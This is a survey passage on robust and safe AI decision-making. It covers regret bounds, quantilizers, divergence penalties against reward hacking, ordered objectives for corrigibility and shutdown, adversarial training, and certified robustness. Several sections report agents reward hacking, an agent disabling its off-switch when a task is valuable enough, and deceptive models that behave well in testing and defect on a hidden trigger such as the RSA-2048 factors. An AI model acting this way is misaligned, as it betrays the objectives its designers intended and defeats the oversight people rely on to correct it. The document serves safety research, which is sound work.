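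*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers multi-step tasks. In one of its model classes, a hypothesis recommends an action in each state and gives a lower bound on the expected value of the reward plus a score for the next state. It doesn't restrict what the other actions do. An agent can use such a hypothesis even if it can't predict the next state.

These bounds do not remove the difficulty that Du and colleagues found, because hypotheses that allow for error can be true and still be hard to learn. The approximate linear model is itself a family of sets, one for each choice of weights, and each set contains every pattern of rewards within e of the weighted sum. In the problem with a million actions, an agent that knows the correct set can guarantee itself a reward of at least 1 − e. An agent that doesn't know the set must find the rewarding action to get close to this,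 which takes about 500,000 attempts.

Regret bounds of this kind also fail if the world contains *traps*, mistakes that the agent can never undo. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and nothing indicates which, no agent can have low regret in both worlds. Planning for the least favourable distribution can make an agent avoid a door it has reason to think is dangerous, but it can't reveal which door is safe. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend as an introduction, covers traps alongside regret and learnability.

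### Caution and computation

The most obvious objection is that the agent will be too cautious. Suppose the lamp in the earlier example turns red 80 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes the payment of 0.4 has no regret by Kosoy's measure, although betting on red would have earned twice as much. Past results don't change its choice, because its hypothesis allows the probability of red to drop to 0.3 in the next round.

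The designer can reduce this caution by adding narrower hypotheses, such as that the probability of red is a fixed unknown number. A regret bound that covers every hypothesis on the list applies to each one that is true, so if this narrower hypothesis is true, the agent must eventually earn almost 0.8 per round. It settles for less only when none of its narrower hypotheses is true.

The agent's caution also depends on how much probability the hypotheses in M assign to remote disasters. If M includes a world in which a meteor is certain to kill everyone tomorrow, that world is the worst case whatever the agent does, so the agent plans only for its last day. If every distribution in M instead gives the meteor a probability of one in a billion, the disaster lowers the value of all plans by almost the same tiny amount. It then affects the agent's choice only when a precaution takes almost no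 effort, such as calling one's parents. The rule is therefore only as reasonable as the set the designer supplies, and the theory does not specify how large that set should be.

The title of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) makes a claim about the worst case. Even if that claim is right, it doesn't settle the objection, which is about how much performance infra-Bayesian agents lose in ordinary conditions.

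The other main objection is that the agent may not be able to compute its decisions. It has to find the worst distribution for each policy and then the policy whose worst case is best. For a single decision, if a few linear constraints define the set of distributions, this is a linear program that the simplex method can solve. For a task with many steps, the calculation is still manageable if the opponent can choose separately in each state, because the agent can work backwards from the end. If the opponent's choices in different states depend on one another, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases. Learning the sets at the same time takes more computation, and a regret bound limits only the reward lost, not the computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this question for bandits, where each round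 is a single decision.

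## Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

An agent with a misspecified value model still receives the reward its designers want, even if it predicts that reward badly. But designers often can't measure what they want, so they train the agent on a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in Coastrunners, a boat-racing game. It went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

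Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a similar failure in a traffic simulator, where the aim is to shorten journeys and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journeys, but self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the agent earns a high proxy reward and a poor true one, usually in situations that ordinary behaviour almost never produces.

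### A small average error

Suppose an AI system has a million possible actions. Its *base policy*, a trusted way of acting such as imitating people, takes each of them equally often. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best action has a true reward of 1. The proxy reward equals the true reward for every action except one, which has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2. The proxy's average error under the base policy is two in a million, but an agent that maximises the proxy takes the faulty action every time and earns a true reward of 0. With a billion actions, the average error would be a thousand times smaller and the agent would lose just as much.

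In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove that low error on the training data does not ensure low regret, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The optimiser searches for the highest score, so one large overestimate of an action's reward is enough to lead it to that action.

Collecting more data helps only slowly. A sample of 100,000 actions from the base policy would miss the faulty one about 90 per cent of the time. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that some reward hacking is inevitable when the number of possible states is large, because any finite sample includes too few of the rare, very harmful ones. He recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

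The guarantee holds again if the error is small on every action. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than e, the action with the highest proxy reward has a true reward within 2e of the best, because its proxy reward may be up to e too high and the best action's up to e too low. A small average error is also enough, but the limit depends on how rare the rarest action is in the data. In the example, each action makes up a millionth of the data, so the average error must be below 5 × 10^(−8) to ensure that no single error exceeds 0.05 and the loss stays within 0.1.

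Designers can rarely check either condition, but they can limit how far the agent departs from the base policy. If the agent takes each action at most C times as often as the base policy does, its average error is at most C times the base policy's.

### Choosing at random among the best actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that sets this limit directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a *quantilizer*. The quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's choices. It then picks one at random, in the same proportions as the base policy.

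If the base policy takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is therefore at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that the action does, with h(a) never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·h(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. The faulty action in the example reaches this limit. It ranks first, so it is one of the 10,000 actions that the quantilizer keeps, whereas a maximiser would take it every time. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

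Taylor also proved that the quantilizer earns the highest expected proxy reward of any strategy that raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. This limit matters because an opponent who decides where the harm lies would put all of it on the action whose probability has risen most. *When to use quantilization* points out that many ways of mixing imitation with optimisation lack such a limit. For example, an agent that adds a bonus for typical actions to the proxy reward and maximises the total still always takes the same action, which may be the worst one.

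The best value of q depends on the base policy's expected hidden harm, k. Suppose the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, so the true reward is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 10^(−6), the best q is about 0.0014 and the guarantee is 0.999. If the rare disaster is 10,000 times worse, k is 0.01, the best q rises to 0.14 and the guarantee falls to 0.86. When k is 0.5 or more, the best q is 1, which means imitating the base policy.

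In practice nobody knows k exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of how a designer would estimate it and where a trustworthy base policy would come from. Lowering q seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, so a designer who adjusts q based on results may keep lowering it until the system fails, possibly without warning.

The quantilizer cannot take any action that the base policy never takes, however good. Repeated use also weakens the bound. A quantilizer that makes ten separate decisions with q = 0.01 can make one particular sequence of ten actions 10^20 times as likely as it is under the base policy. Applying the rule once to whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the agent can then choose only among plans that the base policy could produce in full.

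### When the proxy also underrates actions

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy can only overrate an action. Carey shows that if the proxy can also underrate actions by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1/q − 1), which is 0.99 for c = 0.01 and q = 0.01. Underrated good actions can then offset overrated bad ones, so the base policy can look harmless on average even though the quantilizer may keep the bad actions and drop the good ones.

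If the proxy can both overrate and underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If it can underrate actions without limit but overrates them by at most a fixed amount, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between the two. *When to use quantilization* considers the first case the appropriate one for a fully autonomous system, whose actions can have enormous consequences, good or bad. It leaves open whether some valuable narrower tasks satisfy Taylor's assumption.

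Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxy rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned proxy reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey penalised this trick in the true reward but not in the proxy. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring recordings of human play.

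In all three of Carey's tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than an agent trained to maximise the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. The theorem concerns a quantilizer that knows the base policy exactly, whereas Carey had to train networks on a limited number of recordings. There were 380 recordings for pinball, so the top 1 per cent amounted to fewer than four games.

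### A penalty that ignores rare events

Developers of chatbots commonly use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to maximise

expected proxy reward − β·KL, where KL = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/π0(a)).

Here π is the new policy, π0 is the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6.

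The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U(a)/β), where U(a) is the proxy reward. Suppose that in the million-action example every ordinary action scores 1 and the faulty one scores 2. With β = 0.2, the policy takes the faulty action about 1.5 times in 10,000. Halving the penalty to β = 0.1 raises this to about 2 per cent of the time, and halving it again to β = 0.05 raises it to more than 99 per cent.

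*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample that works for every β. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0. If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

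Such a policy raises the chance of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some number c, and leaves the rest of the behaviour almost unchanged. This raises the mean reward by at least about c. The table gives three such policies for a base policy under which the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. The last column shows χ², another measure of divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer.

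| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 10^(−2) | 15 | 0.15 | 10^5 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−18) | 10^(−5) | 15 | 0.0003 | 10^8 |
| 10^9 | 10^(−27) | 10^(−6) | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 10^15 |

The third policy changes only one output in a million. If every output has a true value between 0 and 1, the average true value can't change by more than a millionth, even though the mean proxy reward has risen by 1,500. Training has achieved almost nothing, and the KL divergence doesn't reveal this. If some outputs could do unlimited harm, the same construction could make the policy much worse than the base policy.

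With light tails, the trick requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the chance that the reward exceeds t is e^(−t), raising the mean reward from 1 to 11 takes a KL divergence of at least 7.6. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

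Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as the tails do. Suppose true values follow the standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for outputs with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every true value. But almost all of the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores can't push the average true value above 1.

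Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chatbot, the larger model's rewards were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the evidence that its rewards were light-tailed was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the chatbot's usual output. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write this string that producing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the KL divergence to 13.35 but the mean reward by only about 0.02.

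The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find one of the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might still allow real improvement. However, other researchers had already found in experiments that too much optimisation lowers true quality. Since the tails look light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value.

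A designer can exclude the counterexample by capping the reward, but this may create a new error. Stock trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and an agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A bound that counts rare events

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how well the proxy works on the base policy's behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if, over the situations and actions that arise under that policy, its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r > 0. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They measure divergence by

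χ² = Σ π(x)²/π0(x) − 1,

where x is a combination of situation and action, and π(x) and π0(x) are its shares of each policy's time. Their theorem is

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

Here G is the gain in true reward over the base policy and P is the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

In these units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Changing the policy can raise this error's average by at most √χ². Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from P and dividing by r gives the bound.

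A quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy rewards are normal and r = 0.9. With q = 0.1, the mean proxy reward rises by 1.75 standard deviations and χ² is 9, so the true reward rises by at least 0.50. With q = 0.01, the proxy gain is 2.67 but χ² is 99, and the bound drops to −1.86, which no longer rules out reward hacking. Selecting this strongly requires a better proxy to keep a guaranteed gain. If r is 0.99, the true reward rises by at least 1.27 with the same quantilizer.

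The third policy in the table has a proxy gain of about 1,700 standard deviations, but its √χ² is about 32 million, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement unless r is almost exactly 1. If the rewards have such heavy tails that their standard deviation is infinite, the correlation is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply.

RLHF normally compares policies by the probabilities of their actions, not by the situations they lead to. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but in longer tasks small changes to each action can add up. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the proxy rewarded savings, so a policy often gave slightly less insulin and drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in general almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs.

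They trained agents on a faulty proxy reward in five simulated settings. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better in every row.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
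| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in all five settings. The χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose settings but little in the pandemic setting, where a KL penalty on situations alone did slightly better, at −10.24. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between runs.

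The figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer could not choose it this way without observing the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r. The algorithm also estimates χ² with a second neural network, so the proof covers only an idealised version of it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that the method optimises one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for others with the same correlation, and proposes optimising against the whole class of such proxies.

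### Putting shutdown before the task

An agent with a divergence penalty still has one combined objective, in which enough proxy reward can outweigh anything else. In a companion paper to *Intrinsic Barriers*, Aran Nayebi proves that such an objective cannot provide a general guarantee of *corrigibility* (accepting correction and shutdown). If the agent maximises a single unconstrained reward, a valuable enough task can make disabling the off-switch worthwhile.

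Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order:

1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off-switch accessible to them.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent may not give up any amount of a higher-priority objective to gain on a lower one. All five objectives are bounded, so a large enough gap between their weights can enforce this order. For example, if the task reward lies between 0 and 1 and any interference with the switch lowers the second objective by at least 0.05, a weight above 20 on that objective ensures that interference always lowers the weighted total.

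The theorem concerns a game in which a person and an AI system each see only part of the situation. The system can propose an action and wait, and the person can approve it or switch the system off. If the weights satisfy the stated conditions, the optimal policy is corrigible, regardless of what the person knows or how rationally they choose. Nayebi extends the result to tasks with many steps and to new agents that the system builds. By contrast, a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers, as *Embedded Agency* notes.

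These results assume that the system has the correct objectives and plans perfectly. If it learns the objectives with some error, or plans imperfectly, Nayebi bounds the probability of failure and shows that the bound worsens linearly, not exponentially, which is a form of graceful degradation. A second result, that the probability of losing control stays strictly below 1, is much weaker because it allows a probability of 0.99. Learned objectives are also proxies. In the example with the weight of 20, a learned version of the second objective that is wrong by 0.05 could miss the interference altogether.

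Tampering removes the guarantee, since an attacker may replace the objectives. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent, including those altered by an attacker, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Given any program, one can imagine an agent that behaves well while running it and disables its off-switch if the program stops. An algorithm that could correctly check every agent could therefore also decide whether any program stops.

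This does not rule out verifying a particular agent with a known design. Nayebi also gives an efficient randomised procedure for checking an agent over a limited number of steps. An agent that misbehaves only after those steps would pass, so he proposes repeating short audits throughout deployment.

One reader of Nayebi's work doubted that ranking objectives in a strict order is practical. The reader argued that an agent maximising expected values in that order will rarely consider anything beyond the first objective, because almost any two actions differ at least slightly in their effect on it. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are tests of the next step only, not long-range forecasts. For example, waiting for approval always satisfies the first objective. The reader accepted this but thought it would be hard to build a capable system that considers safety only one step ahead.

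Designers have to specify by hand the order and weights of the objectives, what counts as access to the switch, what the system should compare its effects with, and which future options it must preserve. Another reader asked where the list of objectives forbids killing everyone, which would leave nobody to use the switch. Nayebi answered that the fourth objective already discourages this, because it would destroy so many future options, and that a designer could also add a prohibition to the second.

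Nayebi keeps the list short for a theoretical reason. He proves that for some problems, N agents with M objectives must exchange on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits to agree to within ε, and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. That conclusion depends on how many objectives human values require. Ignoring constants, two agents with a billion objectives and ε = 0.01 would need to exchange about 27 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes, far less than the text used to train a large language model. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, as it would be if every state of the world needed its own objective. Some of Nayebi's other bounds do grow with the number of states, and for agents with limited computing power, the resources required can grow exponentially with that number.

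## Training a model not to fail on any input

Quantilizers and divergence penalties make disasters rarer, but they still allow some. A widely used system makes so many decisions that even a rare disaster is likely to happen eventually. In a high-stakes setting even one disaster is unacceptable, so designers want a model that behaves acceptably on every input it could receive.

### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

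In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler says one main part of the alignment problem is that it is hard to tell whether an action was good. Even if people can always tell, they can check only a sample of what a model does.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers how much a sample of test inputs can show. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n test inputs and will face m more of the same kind, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. The chance of at least one failure in deployment is then m/(n + m + 1). If the model handles as many inputs in deployment as in the test, this chance is about one half. To bring it below 1 per cent, developers would need about 99 test inputs for every input in deployment. In practice, models handle more inputs in deployment than in testing. After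 50,000 successful tests, the chance of a failure somewhere in the next 100 million inputs is above 99.9 per cent.

The assumption about failure rates is pessimistic, and developers may have other reasons to trust a model. But the calculation also assumes that deployment looks exactly like the test, which is optimistic. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, could look for differences between the two, and the date alone might be enough to tell them apart.

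### Three routes to worst-case performance

In 2018 Paul Christiano described three ways to pursue worst-case performance: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He aimed to prevent only failures in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively bad, not honest mistakes. He also assumed an overseer who is considerably smarter than the model and can recognise a catastrophic output.

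In *adversarial training*, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs on which the model fails. Developers add those inputs to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the search. One objection is that the adversary must find every kind of failure, because a single one it misses could cause a catastrophe. Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year-long search would reach about the 24th failure, and a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more. Because the world is much larger than any training process, the model would keep failing in ways the search had not found.

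*Verification* replaces the search with a mathematical proof that no input makes the model behave badly. Such proofs are hard to find for large models, and they need a specification, an exact statement of what counts as bad behaviour. Nobody can write one for "does no serious harm". Christiano suggests using a learned model of the overseer as the specification, though the proof would then be only as reliable as that learned model. It would be acceptable for the learned model to be very slow, because developers would need it only while checking the faster model, not in deployment.

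One reader objected that proving a property might require consulting the specification orders of magnitude more often than training does, and that the gap would widen in complex environments. Christiano replied that this isn't necessarily true if the property is easy to satisfy. For example, even a model with random parameters may never do anything catastrophic, so avoiding catastrophe might take little of a trained model's capacity.

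*Transparency* means examining how a model reaches its outputs. Christiano imagines aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that the humans faithfully solve any problem they are given. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans cooperate only for fear of death and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

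Christiano argues that this route might not require anyone to consider every input. Training makes a model intelligent only by rewarding what it does on the training data, so any part capable of deliberate harm must already be active on that data. Developers could study that activity directly, and later researchers have also tried to estimate rare failures from a model's weights. But nobody can guarantee that these tools will reveal every failure in a form people understand, and developers who keep training away the failures they find may be left with hidden ones. Christiano therefore advises a team with any doubts about its methods to treat finding such a failure as a near miss and rethink the project.

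### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Ordinary adversarial training cannot find some failures because the adversary cannot construct the inputs that trigger them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had factored at the time. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains the two primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. If someone later publishes the factors, they may appear in the model's input during deployment.

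*Relaxed adversarial training*, which Christiano also proposed, lets the adversary describe an input without producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on such an input, and training penalises the model if it would.

The descriptions need limits. No model could pass if the adversary were allowed to submit "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". Christiano would exclude such descriptions, whereas *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* weights each one by how likely it is to come true. The estimated risk is roughly the largest value, over all descriptions, of

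P(a deployment input fits the description) · P(the model misbehaves, given that it fits).

If an input has a 5 per cent chance of matching a description and the model would misbehave on 90 per cent of matching inputs, the risk is 4.5 per cent. A far-fetched description adds almost nothing to the risk because an input is very unlikely to match it.

The second factor is the hard one to estimate, because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can build and has to work out from the model's internals what would happen. Relaxed adversarial training therefore depends on transparency tools that a deceptive model cannot fool. The overseer is also an amplified version of the model (the model with extra help, at first including people), so if the model is misaligned, the overseer may be too. One suggested precaution is to have an earlier, trusted version do the checking, then find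 the training step at which the problem appeared and retrain from just before it. This works only if the model can't learn to deceive its predecessor between checks.

### The injury experiment

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested ordinary adversarial training on a task that Christiano had suggested. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a system that received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody was injured.

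An injury counted if the new sentence introduced it or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. It had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The team chose this task because people without special training could recognise a failure, so it could set aside the problem of judging outputs.

One language model, trained on fan fiction, wrote candidate sentences. A second, much smaller model, the filter, estimated the chance that each one contained an injury. A catastrophic failure was a sentence containing an injury that the filter let through. The first filter was trained on about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote examples that fooled it, another language model paraphrased these to produce more, and contractors later used a rewriting tool to find further failures. After each round, the team trained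 a new filter on all the examples collected so far.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the last figure runs from 31 to 67. Adversarial training had roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. Starting from 26 minutes, that time would have to double about 12 more times before an adversary needed a working year of 2,000 hours to find one.

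Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 random examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final filters each missed two of them. The team estimated that 0.003 per cent of the sentences that passed the original filter contained injuries, compared with 0.002 per cent for the final filter, a difference well within the margin of error.

Most of the reliability came from a very strict threshold. The filter rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of describing an injury. This alone cut the share of sentences describing an injury from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent, or roughly 800-fold. Quality fell only slightly. Raters comparing sentences from the final system with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered sentence 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss. However, the filter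 rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences and more than half of all the candidates the generator proposed. This was workable because a story has many acceptable next sentences. Such a strict threshold would be much less workable for a task with only one right answer.

The team estimated that finding one failure by checking random outputs of the original system would have required labeling about 30,000 of them, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the tool to search for failures could find one for about $8.

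Ziegler later published a more critical assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its original aim, which was a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final filter estimated the chance of injury at 0.10 per cent and let the sentence through. Ziegler said that the team's first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted the misleading impression.

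He also doubted that the filter had improved in general, even though search times had doubled. It may have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples without becoming more reliable on other inputs. Most of those examples were borderline, because the contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The team had also updated the filter only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using tactics that worked.

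The choice of task was another weakness. The filter could fail because it misinterpreted a sentence, the kind of unintentional mistake Christiano had set aside. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little from that about how to stop a capable model from deliberately causing harm. Ziegler preferred tasks in which only a competent model could cause the catastrophe. He didn't think the project proved that adversarial training fails, since poor choices in the training process could explain the result.

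### Certificates for image classifiers

Researchers have proved worst-case guarantees for image classifiers, but these are much narrower than a guarantee of never failing on any input. A certificate for a particular image proves that the classifier's label stays the same under any change to the image whose total size is at most a radius ε. This avoids the specification problem, because "the label does not change" is easy to write down, unlike a definition of a cat.

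The usual measure of change is Euclidean (L2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. Colour values run from 0 to 1, in 255 steps. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such values. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or all of them to change by about two-thirds of a step each.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K·d, then K is a *Lipschitz constant* of the network. For a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of its output f(x), the label stays the same within a radius of |f(x)|/K around x. An output of 0.3 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.3.

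Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but often one too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give K = 1,024, even if no real image produces the worst case in every layer at once. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds its network largely from operations that preserve distances exactly, so each layer has a constant of 1 and the product is also 1.

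The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the proof covers the stated radius. AOL and BRO are earlier methods of the same type. The last two rows are for networks also trained on computer-generated images.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
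|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt (2026), 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026), 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO (2025), extra data | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026), 512 million parameters, extra data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Hu and colleagues describe the last row as the best result of its kind. A network's empirically robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly after the attacks that researchers have tried. This figure must lie between the network's certified and clean accuracy. For the best network, it is therefore between 81.7 and 92.7 per cent at the smallest radius, and between 55.8 and 92.7 per cent at the largest. New attacks and better proofs can only narrow these ranges, the attacks by lowering the upper limit and the proofs by raising the lower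 one.

The first three rows show the conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy of the three and the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius. Enlarging LipNeXt without extra data raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for different radii. The network for a radius of 36/255 reached 57.0 per cent clean and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 41.0 and 22.4 per cent for the network trained for a radius of 1.

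### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* can certify a classifier without any knowledge of its internal structure. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, it builds a smoothed classifier that runs the original on many copies of the image with random noise added, then returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each label's share of the vote can change only slightly. The noise is added after the opponent has chosen the image, just as a linear-programming solver can add noise to its input after an opponent has chosen it.

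*Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ^(−1)(p1) − Φ^(−1)(p2)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p1 is a lower confidence bound on the leading label's share of the vote, and p2 is an upper bound on the runner-up's. The function Φ^(−1) converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 raise it to 0.58. More noise would also enlarge the radius if the shares stayed the same, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

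The guarantee is probabilistic because the vote covers only a sample of noisy copies, and large radii require a large sample. If the classifier gives the same label to all the copies in a sample of 1,000, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, it is only 0.95. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast by replacing much of this sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network.

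The classifier also has to classify noisy images accurately. The same paper lists results for an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR-10, with the size of a change measured by adding up the absolute changes in all the values. At a radius of 0.5, a network trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 10.2 per cent, about the same as guessing among the dataset's ten labels. Training on noisy images raised this to 69.8 per cent. The certified accuracy with noisy training fell fairly steadily at larger radii, to 43.7 per cent at 2 and 29.2 per cent at 3.

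Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so a figure of 81.7 per cent means that almost one image in five has either the wrong label or no certificate at that radius. A certificate also covers only changes within the radius. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a person but can move it much further than any radius in the table. *Position* therefore argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

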